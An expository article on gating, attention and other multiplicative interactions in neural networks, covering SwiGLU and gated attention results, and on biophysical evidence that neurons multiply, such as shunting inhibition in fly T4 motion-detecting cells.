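# Gating, attention and other multiplicative interactions in deep learning, and whether the brain has anything like them

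## The artificial neuron as a weighted sum, and what counts as biologically plausible

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units that pass numbers to one another. The units are based on a simplified model of the nerve cell. Each one adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and responds according to the total. Deep learning stacks these units in many layers and adjusts the weights by training on examples. The loose resemblance to nerve cells gave the field its vocabulary and the usual explanation of why the method might work.

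Modern networks also multiply signals together. Long short-term memory (LSTM), first published in 1997, is a recurrent network, meaning that it feeds its earlier activity back in as input. In its usual form, it controls its memory with three gates. A gate is a computed value, usually between 0 and 1, that multiplies another signal to let it through, weaken it or block it. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's large language models, relies on attention, which scores how relevant each piece of the input is to each other piece and mixes the pieces in proportion to the scores. *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them* treats both gating and attention as cases of the multiplicative interaction, an operation that multiplies two signals, both computed from the current input.

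Networks thus became far more capable while adopting operations with no obvious counterpart in a nerve cell. In *The neuroscience of transformers*, König and Negrello (2026) credit the transformer's leap in performance to a change of architecture, not merely to larger versions of existing designs, and they name multiplication between parts of the input as a defining feature of that change. They also describe much current progress as a matter of scaling and engineering. Researchers had long kept a list of ways in which artificial networks differ from brains, such as continuous outputs instead of electrical pulses and one-way processing instead of loops, but König and Negrello point out that transformer attention does not fit neatly anywhere on it. The blog post *A Neural Network* (2023) argues that a designer who held too closely to the brain metaphor might have passed over attention, which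 has no good biological interpretation.

It is uncertain whether the brain has multiplicative interactions. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, list attention and gating among the computations that neuroscientists find across many brain areas, but they also judge that LSTMs "cannot be easily related to biological neural circuits". The brain may do something similar by quite different means.

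### The weighted-sum unit

The older kind of unit, the weighted-sum unit, multiplies each input by a fixed learned weight, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function:

y = f(Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and f is the nonlinear function. Most versions also add a constant inside the brackets. A common choice of f leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. With inputs 2, 1 and 3 and weights 0.5, −1 and 0.4, the total is 1 − 1 + 1.2 = 1.2, so the output is also 1.2. If the second input rises to 3, the total falls to −0.8 and the output is 0.

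In the usual biological reading, each x is the activity of a sending neuron, each w is the strength of the synapse through which its signals arrive, and the sum is the combined effect of those signals on the receiving cell. The output y is that cell's firing rate.

This unit descends from the idealised neuron that McCulloch and Pitts described in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), where they set out to show that networks of such neurons could compute statements of propositional logic. Their neuron either fires or does not. It fires when a fixed number of its excitatory synapses are active within a very short window, but a single active inhibitory synapse always prevents it from firing. The network's structure does not change with time, so it has no learned weights, and one neuron can influence another more strongly only by placing several synapses on it.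 Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron introduced learned weights in 1958, and units with graded outputs became common in the late 1980s.

Unlike a negative weight, the inhibitory veto amounts to multiplying the neuron's output by zero when signals are 0 and 1, so the first artificial neuron had a crude gate. McCulloch and Pitts then proved that the veto makes no difference to what such networks can compute. A network in which each inhibitory synapse only raises the threshold by one can give the same results, though perhaps after a different delay. They were cautious about what such proofs show, and after arguing that a network that learns has an equivalent with unchanging connections, they added that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation".

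### What a real neuron does with its inputs

A neuron keeps a voltage across its membrane, with the inside at rest roughly 70 millivolts below the outside. Branching fibres called dendrites carry incoming signals toward the cell body, and one long fibre, the axon, carries the output away. The junction where an axon meets another cell is called a synapse. A pulse arriving there releases a chemical transmitter that opens channels in the receiving membrane, and charged atoms flow through. This flow raises the membrane voltage at an excitatory synapse, and lowers it or holds it down at an inhibitory one. Once the voltage near the start of the axon passes a threshold, the cell fires a spike, a pulse about a millisecond long whose size does not depend on the strength of the input. The number of spikes per second, called the firing rate, does vary with the input, and y is supposed to represent this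 rate.

A synapse changes the membrane's conductance, the ease with which charge crosses it. The resulting current is I = g(E − V), where g is the conductance the synapse opens, V is the membrane voltage and E is the voltage at which current through the synapse's channels would stop. The same synapse therefore has less effect when V is close to E, and V depends on the other active synapses. The weighted sum ignores this and gives each input a fixed effect per unit of signal, as if all the synapses sat at one point on the cell and did not affect one another.

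Most neurons in the cerebral cortex are pyramidal cells, which excite their targets, many of which are in distant areas. They have dendrites around the cell body and at the top of a long trunk that reaches toward the surface of the cortex, so inputs from different sources can land far apart on one cell. The remaining neurons are interneurons, whose axons stay nearby. Most interneurons are inhibitory, with some acting at the cell body of a pyramidal cell and others on its dendrites.

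### A fixed weight and a computed factor

A multiplicative interaction is a product of two quantities that both change with the input, such as a gate g and a signal x that are each the output of another unit. The weighted sum also contains a product in every term, wx, but only x changes with the input, because the weight w is fixed after training. If w is 0.5, raising x by 2 always raises the sum by 1. In the product gx, raising x by 2 raises the result by 2 when g is 1, by 1 when g is 0.5, and not at all when g is 0.

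A synapse is well suited to multiplying a signal by a fixed weight. Its strength depends on lasting features of the junction, such as how much transmitter the axon releases and how many channels the receiving membrane holds, so no other cell has to supply the weight. In *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1*, Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) match the summing unit to the cell body, the branches of an input line to the branches at the end of an axon, and the small multiplying element on each connection to the synapse. To multiply by a computed factor, that element needs a second input, from a third neuron, that sets the weight afresh each time. An ordinary axon arriving at an ordinary dendrite does not obviously provide this input, since on the standard reading it just adds another term to the sum.

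Giunti and Garavaglia look for the second input in axo-axonic synapses, where one axon ends on another and alters its signalling or transmitter release, and in interactions between neighbouring synapses on a dendrite. Both exist, but they require only that one input modulate the effect of another, which is a much weaker requirement than multiplication.

Baldi and Vershynin (2022), in *The Quarks of Attention*, make the same distinction. They call networks of weighted-sum units the "Standard Model", which excludes every product except weight times output. An extra product is one more software operation in a digital simulation, but they note that in a physical network it needs "actual wires and physical mechanisms". Different physical mechanisms can have the same formula. Suppose neuron A sends a signal x through a weight w to neuron B, and a third neuron supplies a factor g. The contribution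 to B is wxg whether g scales A's output or the synapse between A and B. In tissue, however, scaling A's output would change what all of A's targets receive, while scaling the synapse would change only B's input.

Addition can imitate part of what a gate does. A large negative input silences a unit whose f cuts off at zero, and Baldi and Vershynin count this as a form of attention that stays within the Standard Model. McCulloch and Pitts used much the same method to replace a veto. Weakening a signal by a fixed proportion is harder. To halve a total of 3, an inhibitory input must subtract 1.5, but the same input would reduce a total of 8 only to 6.5, whereas a gate of one half would reduce it to 4.

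Giunti and Garavaglia counted how much of GPT-3, a transformer language model that OpenAI described in 2020, falls outside the older reading of parameters as synaptic strengths. The model has about 174.6 billion fixed parameters and computes another 4.7 million for each token (a word or piece of a word). Half of the computed values are only added, which leaves about 2.4 million per token that multiply something. At GPT-3's maximum text length of 2,048 tokens, that is 4.8 billion, or under 3% of the number of fixed parameters. The share grows with the length of the text, and a model of the same shape would have as many computed factors as fixed parameters at about 74,000 tokens. The count does not measure importance, as Giunti and Garavaglia warn, but it does mean that the great majority of what GPT-3 stores can still be read as synaptic strengths, to whatever extent that reading is valid.

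The weighted-sum unit is less biologically plausible than the textbook picture suggests. It outputs a real number, whereas neurons send spikes, a difference that *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (2024) includes among its criteria. A unit can also have positive weights to some targets and negative weights to others, whereas real neurons mostly follow Dale's law, under which a cell either excites all its targets or inhibits them all. Yang and Wang show how to build networks that follow this law, but standard networks do not. Convolutional networks, which became the main method for image recognition after 2012, apply one set of weights at every position in the image. The brain has separate synapses for each position and no known means of copying a strength from one to the next. Backpropagation, the usual training method, needs a kind of global coordination that researchers have long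 considered implausible in the cortex, as *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) recounts. Treating weights as fixed is also a simplification, since real synapses change strength within hundreds of milliseconds according to the sending neuron's recent activity.

Artificial neurons already resembled biological ones only loosely, and gates and attention weakened the resemblance further. After most earlier departures from biology, each step of the network's calculation could still be matched to some part of a neuron, but it is unclear whether multiplicative interactions can be matched in this way.

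### Four questions to ask of a mechanism

Researchers often call models biologically plausible or implausible, but the notion is "not universally defined", as *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* acknowledges. *Dendritic Localized Learning* (2025) offers three criteria, all of which concern how a network learns rather than what it computes after learning. *Biologically plausible local synaptic learning rules robustly implement deep supervised learning* adopts an even narrower sense, in which the rule for changing a synapse may use only information available at that synapse. According to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), judgments of plausibility usually rest on "rather stylized assumptions about the brain". Love (2020), in *Levels of biological plausibility*, calls such judgments vacuous and proposes naming the findings a model has to explain, then letting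 rival models compete to explain them. For gates and attention, this means asking several specific questions instead of asking whether they are biologically plausible.

Whether neurons or synapses can perform the operation is a question of biophysics. A useful answer includes how exact the product is and over what range of inputs it holds, because a cell that multiplies only weak inputs is not a general multiplier. A group of cells may also perform the operation together. *Pyramidal Columns Acting as Attention Heads* (2026) suggests that interconnected neurons could jointly compute the softmax, the step in attention that turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

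A biologically plausible mechanism needs the right kind of wiring, and enough of it. A cortical pyramidal cell typically has thousands of synapses. A few well-placed contacts could deliver a single factor that scales the cell's whole output, but a separate factor for each synapse would take thousands of contacts, each in exactly the right spot. Anatomists can look for these contacts and count them, so a proposal can fail on anatomical grounds even if its biophysics is sound.

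A gate is useful only if the connections that compute it have the right strengths. To count as biologically plausible, those strengths usually have to be learnable by a local rule, one that changes a synapse using only signals present at that synapse. Failing this test counts less against a gating circuit than it may seem to, because the circuit might be partly inborn. Yang and Wang point out that backpropagation starts from a blank slate, so it has to do the work that genes, development and learning share in an animal.

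The final criterion is whether anyone has observed neural tissue multiplying in the way proposed. Evidence from biophysics, wiring and learning can show only that a brain could do so, and McCulloch and Pitts proved that quite different networks can give the same results. Recordings therefore have to distinguish multiplication from operations that resemble it. A second input that halves a cell's firing rate at every level of drive has a multiplicative effect, whereas one that removes the same number of spikes per second at each level only adds a negative term to the sum.

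## What multiplying two signals adds to a network

A layer may have to combine two lists of numbers, x and z. In a system that answers questions about pictures, x could describe the picture and z the question. The standard method joins the lists end to end and computes weighted sums, each of which adds terms from x to terms from z. A change in z can then raise or lower a sum, but it cannot alter how much the sum moves when x changes. If the layer multiplies the two lists, z can also alter how much x affects the result.

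The most general way to multiply them is the bilinear form, which has a separate weight for every pair of inputs:

yₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼₖ zᵢ xⱼ

In *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them* (2020), Jayakumar and colleagues add weighted sums of x and z to this expression, so the layer can still do whatever an additive layer does. The drawback is that multiplying takes many more weights than adding. If x, z and y have 100 entries each, the pairs need a million weights (100 × 100 × 100), whereas the additive layer needs 20,000. With 1,000 entries each, the pairs need a billion and the additive layer needs 2 million.

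Most networks therefore use a restricted version. For any given z, the bilinear form is an ordinary layer y = W′x in which each weight in W′ is a weighted sum of the entries of z. Researchers call a network that produces another network's weights a hypernetwork, and Jayakumar and colleagues show that the simplest hypernetworks are exactly the bilinear form with its additive terms. A gate is the special case in which z supplies just one factor for each entry of x, so that y = a ⊙ x, where a is the list of factors and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. If x and z each have 100 entries, computing a from z takes 10,000 weights, or only 100 if a single factor scales all of x. Attention is another restricted case, because it scales the contributions of different parts of the input before adding them. The same restrictions would also reduce the wiring a brain needs.

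### How far addition can go

Suppose a context signal c should let a signal x through when c is 1 and block it when c is 0, and x lies between 0 and 1. The product cx does this. A single weighted-sum unit can do it too, with the output ReLU(x − (1 − c)). ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the common nonlinear function that cuts off negative totals at 0. The product and the unit disagree only when c lies between the extremes:

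| c | x | Product cx | ReLU(x − (1 − c)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

At c = 0.5 the product halves every signal, but the unit subtracts 0.5, which wipes out any signal of 0.5 or less. The unit's error never exceeds 0.25 as long as x stays between 0 and 1, but it grows if x has a wider range. To block signals as large as 10 at c = 0, the unit has to subtract 10(1 − c), so at c = 0.5 it blocks everything up to 5.

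Several additive units together can turn a signal down in proportion. Multiplication reduces to squaring through the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

For x = 3 and y = 5, this gives (64 − 4)/4 = 15. Units that squared their totals would compute the product exactly. ReLU units can only approximate a square with straight segments. Eight ReLU units, four for each square, multiply any two numbers between 0 and 1 with an error of at most 0.016, and they return the correct 0.4 and 0.2 in the two cases that the single unit got wrong. With sixteen units, the largest error is a quarter of that.

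A network can also multiply positive numbers by adding their logarithms, because xy = exp(log x + log y). Baldi and Vershynin use this identity to build a dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results, entirely from weighted-sum units. This takes four layers, with logarithms and exponentials as the nonlinear functions. They estimate that a full attention step, which also includes the softmax, would take about ten. Some neuroscientists have proposed that real neurons also multiply using logarithms.

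Additive networks can approximate products and, with enough units, any continuous function, so the benefit of multiplication is efficiency. Jayakumar and colleagues prove that multiplicative layers can represent exactly some functions that ReLU networks can only approximate, which is unsurprising because a ReLU network's output consists of flat pieces and a product is curved. They attach little weight to this result, since adding a sufficiently exotic nonlinear function would also enlarge the set of functions a network can represent exactly.

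It is less clear how many weights multiplication saves. Jayakumar and colleagues counted the weights that networks needed to come within a fixed error of some simple functions. For gating and dot products, the number seemed to grow exponentially with the length of the lists in an additive network with one hidden layer, but with the square of the length in a multiplicative network. For plain sums, the additive network needed fewer weights. An additive network can represent a dot product without exponentially many weights, because a dot product is a sum of separate products and a small group of ReLU units can approximate each one. Training probably failed to find that solution.

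In another experiment on learning, they trained one network on many tasks at once, each of which was to reproduce either a straight line or a sine wave. Supplying the task's identity as an extra additive input did not help. A multiplicative layer that combined the task's identity with the input learned both kinds of task better and from less data, and its advantage grew with the number of tasks.

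A brain with enough neurons could therefore scale one signal by another even if none of its neurons multiplies. Evidence that an animal's behaviour, or the activity of a whole brain area, follows the product of two signals does not show whether individual neurons multiply.

### Where a gate can act

Another signal could change a weighted-sum unit's total, its output or its weights. Baldi and Vershynin assume that this signal is the output of another unit, and they classify its possible effects by which quantity it changes and whether it adds to that quantity or multiplies it.

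| Target of the signal | Adding | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| The unit's total | One more input to the sum | Scales all the unit's inputs together |
| The unit's output | One more input to each of its targets | Output gating |
| A single weight | Produces a product after all | Synaptic gating |

Adding a signal to a unit's total or output needs only ordinary weighted-sum units. Adding a signal to a weight also requires multiplication, because (w + g)x = wx + gx, and gx is a product of two signals. A biological mechanism that only added to a synapse's strength for a moment would therefore multiply two signals. Scaling the total has the same formula as gating every unit that feeds into it, so Baldi and Vershynin concentrate on output gating and synaptic gating. Synaptic gating is more selective but needs many more control connections. A circuit can also get this selectivity from output gating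 if a second unit copies the first unit's output and the gate acts only on the second.

Baldi and Vershynin then ask how much a gate adds to what a unit can compute. They consider threshold units, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. A unit with n inputs can compute only some of the possible yes-or-no functions of those inputs. Its capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions it can compute, which is the number of bits needed to specify one of them. This roughly measures how much information training has to put into the weights. For large n, a single threshold unit has a capacity of about n². Gating its output with a second threshold unit doubles the capacity to about 2n².

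A single threshold unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two binary inputs. One of the two it can't compute is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. A gate can compute XOR by multiplying the outputs of two threshold units, one that outputs 1 when at least one input is 1 and another that outputs 1 when at least one input is 0.

The gated pair also has twice as many weights as the single unit, so its capacity per weight is the same. Baldi and Vershynin take this as a sign of efficiency, but two ungated threshold units that feed a third also have a capacity of about 2n², so by this measure the gate saves little more than a layer. This is expected, because multiplying zeros and ones is logical AND, which a weighted-sum unit computes exactly. The theorem does not cover intermediate values, where the additive switch went wrong.

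Gating uses far fewer weights than a threshold unit that has a weight for every pair of inputs. With n inputs, that unit has a capacity of about n³/2 but needs about n²/2 weights. For 1,000 inputs, that is about 500,000 weights, compared with 2,000 for the gated pair.

### From sigma-pi units to engineering

Units that multiply are older than most of modern deep learning. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard proposed units in 1982 that multiply their inputs in small clusters and then add up the products. These units became known as sigma-pi units, after the Greek letters for sum and product, and a standard source for them is Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a book that helped to revive research on neural networks. The formula is

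y = f(Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ), where cⱼ is the product of the inputs in cluster j

A sigma-pi unit with two inputs per cluster computes the bilinear form, limited to chosen pairs of inputs. Modellers used these units only occasionally, mostly to let some inputs gate others.

Durbin and Rumelhart (1989), in *Product Units*, introduced a unit that raises each input to a learned power and multiplies the results. This is the same as adding up the inputs' weighted logarithms and exponentiating the total, as in the logarithmic route described above. They argued for the unit partly on biological grounds, putting "biologically plausible" in the subtitle and suggesting a neurobiological interpretation for one arrangement of product and summing units.

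Product units never came into practical use. The blog post *multiplicative neural nets* gives some likely reasons, among them that a negative number raised to a fractional power has no unique value and that computer hardware is built for ordinary matrix operations. Neither problem would apply to a brain, because firing rates are never negative and the brain does not run on that hardware.

The gates that became widely used came from attempts to make networks easier to train. LSTM's gates help it keep a memory stable over many steps. In 2015, highway networks used gates to make very deep networks trainable. In 2017, Yann Dauphin and colleagues introduced the gated linear unit to help error signals travel back through a stack of layers. If the brain turns out to use similar gates, engineers will mostly have developed theirs independently.

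### Gated linear units

Between its attention steps, a transformer passes the list of numbers that represents each token through a feed-forward layer. In the original design, each unit in this layer applies ReLU to a weighted sum of its inputs, and a second matrix of weights then combines the units' outputs. A gated linear unit (GLU) instead computes two weighted sums, u and a, of the same inputs. It then multiplies u by the sigmoid of a, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which lies between 0 and 1.

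The most widely used variant today is SwiGLU, which replaces the sigmoid with the Swish function, aσ(a). *Prox* (2026) sets out the calculation in steps. For an input list x:

u = xW_up

h = Swish(xW_gate)

output = (u ⊙ h)W_down

Both u and h depend on the input, so their product is a multiplicative interaction. Suppose u is 3 and a is 2. The sigmoid of 2 is 0.88, so a GLU outputs 2.64. The Swish of 2 is 1.76, so SwiGLU outputs 5.28. If a falls to −2, the GLU outputs 0.36 and SwiGLU outputs −0.72. The factor in SwiGLU is a gate only in a loose sense, because it can exceed 1 or turn slightly negative. For large positive a, it is nearly equal to a, and the unit then multiplies two weighted sums.

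Even ReLU contains a kind of gate. Baldi and Vershynin point out that it multiplies the weighted sum of its inputs by the output of a threshold unit, which is 1 when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. This gate has to use the same weights as the signal it controls, whereas the gate in a gated linear unit has its own weights.

In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) compared these layers by training otherwise identical transformers to fill in missing stretches of text. A gated layer has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut its width from 3,072 units to 2,048 to keep the number of weights and the amount of computation the same. Shazeer scored the models by log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts held-out text better. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) repeated most of the comparison with models of 223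 million parameters.

| Feed-forward layer | Multiplies two sums? | Log-perplexity, Shazeer | Final loss, 2021 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No | 1.677 | 1.865 |
| Swish | No | 1.683 | 1.865 |
| GLU | Yes, one through a sigmoid | 1.663 | 1.834 |
| Bilinear | Yes, both unchanged | 1.648 | not listed |
| SwiGLU | Yes, one through Swish | 1.636 | 1.806 |

In Shazeer's test, replacing ReLU with SwiGLU lowered perplexity by about 4%. That is small but well outside the variation between repeated shorter runs, whose standard deviation was at most 0.01. Results on language-understanding tests were noisier. The average score on SuperGLUE, a set of such tests, rose from 72.8 to 74.6.

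The bilinear layer multiplies two plain weighted sums, with no sigmoid to act as a gate, yet it achieved about 70% of SwiGLU's gain and did better than the GLU. Swish without the product gave no gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from multiplication itself, so a counterpart in the brain would have to do more than switch signals on and off.

Shazeer offered no explanation, biological or otherwise, for why the design works, and attributed its success to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons as poorly understood. It seeks an explanation in how gating changes the course of training. If that is right, SwiGLU helps networks learn functions that ungated layers could also represent.

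Gated units have largely displaced ReLU layers in language models, according to *Prox*, which lists Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral as users of SwiGLU. A newer example, Meta's open model *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), has 52 layers with 19,968 SwiGLU units each, so these units compute just over a million products of two signals for every token. The matrices that produce the gating factors hold about 6.9 billion weights, more than a quarter of all the weights in the transformer layers. One can still interpret these weights as synaptic strengths, as Giunti and Garavaglia do for GPT-3, but the model uses them only to compute numbers that multiply other signals.

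Multiplying signals can also make extreme values more common. Hinton's lecture slides *Learning Multiplicative Interactions* (2013) note that the product of two variables that each follow a bell curve has a heavy-tailed distribution. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese model with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, limits u to between −10 and 10 and caps the gating factor at 10 to prevent outliers. Neurons' firing rates also have an upper limit. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) offers some evidence that a cap need not harm the layer's performance. It found that small language models, with 9 and 30 million parameters, could replace the unlimited gating factor with one that rises to a peak and then falls back to zero.

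Instead of SwiGLU, the feed-forward blocks of NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) use the older kind of weighted-sum unit, with the output of ReLU squared. Four of these units can still compute xy exactly through the identity given earlier, because the squared ReLU of a number and that of its negative add up to the number's square. The model also has a router with sigmoid gates, which selects the blocks that process each token.

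### A gate on the output of attention

Attention already multiplies signals, but adding a gate improves it further. A transformer layer runs many attention operations side by side, known as heads, and each head produces a weighted average of values from different tokens. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied that average by a sigmoid gate computed from the current token:

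Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Here Y is the output of the head, X is the representation of the current token and W is a learned matrix. In models with 15 billion parameters, the gate lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. Using the same number of extra parameters for more heads lowered it only to 5.953. A version with a single factor for each head added just 1.6 million parameters and reached 5.792, nearly 90% of the full gain. This kind of gate would need the least wiring in a brain.

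Qiu and colleagues conclude that multiplying works better than adding, because adding the extra signal to Y gave a higher perplexity, 5.821. The comparison is not quite fair, since the added signal went through Swish and the multiplied one through a sigmoid. When they multiplied by a Swish signal, perplexity was 5.822, almost the same as with addition, although multiplication still did better on three of four benchmarks. The advantage in perplexity therefore seems to depend on multiplying by a factor that stays between 0 and 1. In Shazeer's feed-forward layers, by contrast, the sigmoid was the least effective choice.

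They offer two explanations for the gain. The first is that without a gate, the matrix that produces the values and the matrix that processes each head's output could be merged into one, because nothing nonlinear separates them. Adding a nonlinear step between them lets the network compute more. The second is that the gates stay mostly shut, with an average value of 0.116, and so filter out material irrelevant to the current token. A gate that could not fall below 0.5 did worse, at 5.900, which supports the filtering explanation.

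A learned gate that ignored the input reached 5.917. Its improvement over the ungated model must come from easier training or from chance variation between runs, because a factor that never changes is another fixed weight, which the next matrix could absorb. Qiu and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to nonlinearity. Well over half of the full gain still comes from factors computed from the input.

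The gate also greatly reduces the attention transformers give to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. The softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to 1, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token is relevant. In the ungated model, an average of 46.7% went to the first token. With the gate, which can shut off a head's output, the share fell to 4.8%. Extreme values inside the network also shrank, and training remained stable at learning rates that made ungated models fail. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) found that output gates reduce extreme values but don't eliminate them in later models that mix standard attention with forms that need less computation.

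Muse Glimmer and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 now use gated attention. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reviews the follow-up studies, which all find that the gate helps but give conflicting explanations.

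## How real neurons multiply

In 1956, long before multiplication became common in artificial networks, Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt, who were studying motion vision in a weevil, proposed that insects detect motion by multiplying signals from neighbouring points in the eye. Valle-Lisboa, Pomi and Mizraji (2023), in *Multiplicative processing in the modeling of cognitive activities in large neural networks*, list several other functions for which researchers have since found evidence of multiplication, including sound localisation and the combination of signals from the two eyes. Much of this evidence shows only that responses follow a product, and additive networks can produce such responses too. In a few neurons, however, researchers have traced the multiplication to the cell's own membrane.

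### A product in the membrane equation

Consider a small cell with a passive membrane, meaning that its channels do not respond to voltage. Once the voltage settles, the currents through all the open channels add up to zero. Each current follows I = g(E − V), so V must be the average of the E's, weighted by the conductances. The formula becomes simpler if the resting voltage and the E of the inhibitory synapses are both 0 and the E of the excitatory synapses is 1:

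V = g_e/(g_e + g_i + g_leak)

Here g_e and g_i are the conductances that the excitatory and inhibitory synapses open, and g_leak is the conductance of channels that are always open. The inhibition in this formula makes other inputs change the voltage less but cannot change the voltage of a resting cell, which is why physiologists call it shunting inhibition. Removing inhibition is called disinhibition.

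Suppose g_leak is 1 and the cell starts with no excitation and a steady inhibition of 4.

| Change | g_e | g_i | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Add excitation | 1 | 4 | 0.17 |
| Remove inhibition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do both | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The separate effects add up to 0.17, but the two changes together raise V to 0.5. Two excitatory inputs, by contrast, raise V by less than the sum of their separate effects. If g_e doubles to 2 while the inhibition stays at 4, V reaches 0.29, which is less than twice 0.17.

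The formula multiplies g_e by the cell's input resistance, 1/(g_e + g_i + g_leak), which is how much a given current changes its voltage. An inhibitory neuron can therefore act as a gate by controlling this resistance. The gate is close to multiplication only when excitation is weak, because g_e also appears in the denominator. With g_leak = 1, removing an inhibitory conductance of 4 multiplies V by 4.6 when g_e is 0.1, by 3 when g_e is 1, and by 1.8 when g_e is 4, whereas a software gate would apply the same factor each time.

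The factor also changes unevenly as the inhibition falls. When g_e is 1, removing half the inhibition raises V from 0.17 to 0.25, only a quarter of the way to the 0.5 it reaches with no inhibition. Strictly speaking, the membrane divides by the inhibition, and it multiplies only in the sense that reducing the inhibition increases V.

### Motion detection in the fly

Hassenstein and Reichardt's model delays the signal from one point in the eye, then multiplies it by the signal from a neighbouring point. If something moves from the first point to the second at a suitable speed, the two signals arrive together and their product is large. If it moves the other way, they arrive at different times and the product is small.

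Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022), in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*, looked for this product in the fruit fly's T4 cells. Each T4 cell responds best to bright edges moving in its preferred direction, which is one of four. An edge moving that way first reaches the input cells called Mi9, which inhibit the T4 cell by releasing glutamate. It then reaches Mi1 and Tm3 cells, which excite the T4 cell, and finally Mi4 and C3 cells, which inhibit it.

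Mi9 cells are active in the dark and fall silent when light arrives. The edge therefore removes inhibition just before it brings excitation, as in the last row of the table. An edge moving the opposite way reaches the Mi4 and C3 cells first, so their inhibition coincides with the excitation while the Mi9 cells are still active.

Groschner and colleagues recorded the voltage of T4 cells in living flies. Puffing glutamate onto the dendrites lowered the voltage by only 3.7 millivolts but lowered the input resistance by 25%, as one would expect from shunting inhibition. The resistance then recovered, and further puffs lowered it again.

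They then silenced the gene for the T4 cell's main glutamate receptor, a chloride channel called GluClα. Glutamate no longer had either effect. The cells' resistance in the dark was also higher, at 6.7 gigaohms instead of 5.3, which suggests that Mi9 cells normally inhibit T4 cells continuously in darkness.

The most direct evidence for the mechanism comes from measurements of resistance during motion. Groschner and colleagues showed each fly the same moving edge many times while injecting different steady currents into the cell. They calculated the resistance at each moment from how much the voltage differed between currents. When a bright edge moved in the preferred direction, the resistance rose to about 147% of its starting value, and the voltage rose just afterwards. Neither bright edges moving the opposite way nor dark edges raised the resistance. In cells without the receptor, the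 resistance started near the peak for normal cells and did not rise further.

Groschner and colleagues also tested whether the membrane equation could reproduce the T4 cell's responses. They recorded from all five types of input cell, converted the voltages into conductances, and put these into the equation with realistic values of E. The calculated voltage closely matched the T4 cell's voltage for bright and dark edges moving in both directions. The model has twelve fitted parameters, so the match shows only that a passive membrane could produce these responses. The measured rise in resistance is stronger evidence that the T4 cell works this way.

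Silencing the receptor made the cells less selective for direction. Groschner and colleagues tested the cells with bright edges moving in 36 directions. For motion 60° away from the preferred direction, normal cells responded at 73% of their peak, and cells with the receptor silenced responded at 90% of theirs.

The treatment also affected behaviour. Flies walked on a floating ball while edges moved across screens around them. Flies that lacked the receptor in both their T4 cells and the similar T5 cells, which respond to dark edges, turned too strongly when bright edges moved but normally when dark edges did. T5 cells have this receptor only on their axons, so the fault probably arises in the dendrites of T4 cells. In another test, the flies' walking controlled the position of a dark bar. Normal flies tended to keep the bar in front of them, but the silenced flies did so no more often than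 expected by chance.

These experiments do not completely isolate multiplication. Silencing the receptor also raised the cells' resting voltage by 12 millivolts, which by itself reduces how much excitation can raise the voltage further. Other inputs also contribute to direction selectivity. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), which models the system from the fly's wiring diagram, attributes the T4 cell's preference mainly to the timing of inhibition from Mi4. *Inhibitory columnar feedback neurons are involved in motion processing in Drosophila* (2026) found that blocking C3 cells, or another inhibitory type called C2, also made T4 cells less selective. Multiplication probably sharpens a preference that delayed inhibition also helps create.

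### Does shunting inhibition divide or subtract?

Most neurons in the mammalian brain send spikes to their distant targets, so a product in the membrane voltage affects those targets only if it also appears in the firing rate. Holt and Koch (1997), in *Shunting Inhibition Does Not Have a Divisive Effect on Firing Rates*, argued that it usually does not. While a cell fires, its voltage repeatedly climbs to the threshold and drops back, so the average stays well above rest and hardly depends on the firing rate. The current through the inhibitory channels depends on this voltage, so it is also nearly constant across firing rates and subtracts from the input instead of dividing it.

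Chance, Abbott and Reyes (2002), in *Gain Modulation from Background Synaptic Input*, give a short derivation. For a simple model neuron firing at a high rate:

rate ∝ (A + IR)/(RC) = A/(RC) + I/C

I is the driving current, R is the input resistance, C is the capacitance (the charge needed to change the voltage by a given amount), and A is a negative constant. Shunting inhibition lowers R, which reduces the voltage the current can produce, IR, but also makes the voltage change faster. These two effects cancel in the term that contains I. With A = −1 and C = 1, halving R from 1 to 0.5 changes the rate from I − 1 to I − 2, so the inhibition subtracts the same amount from the rate at every level of input.

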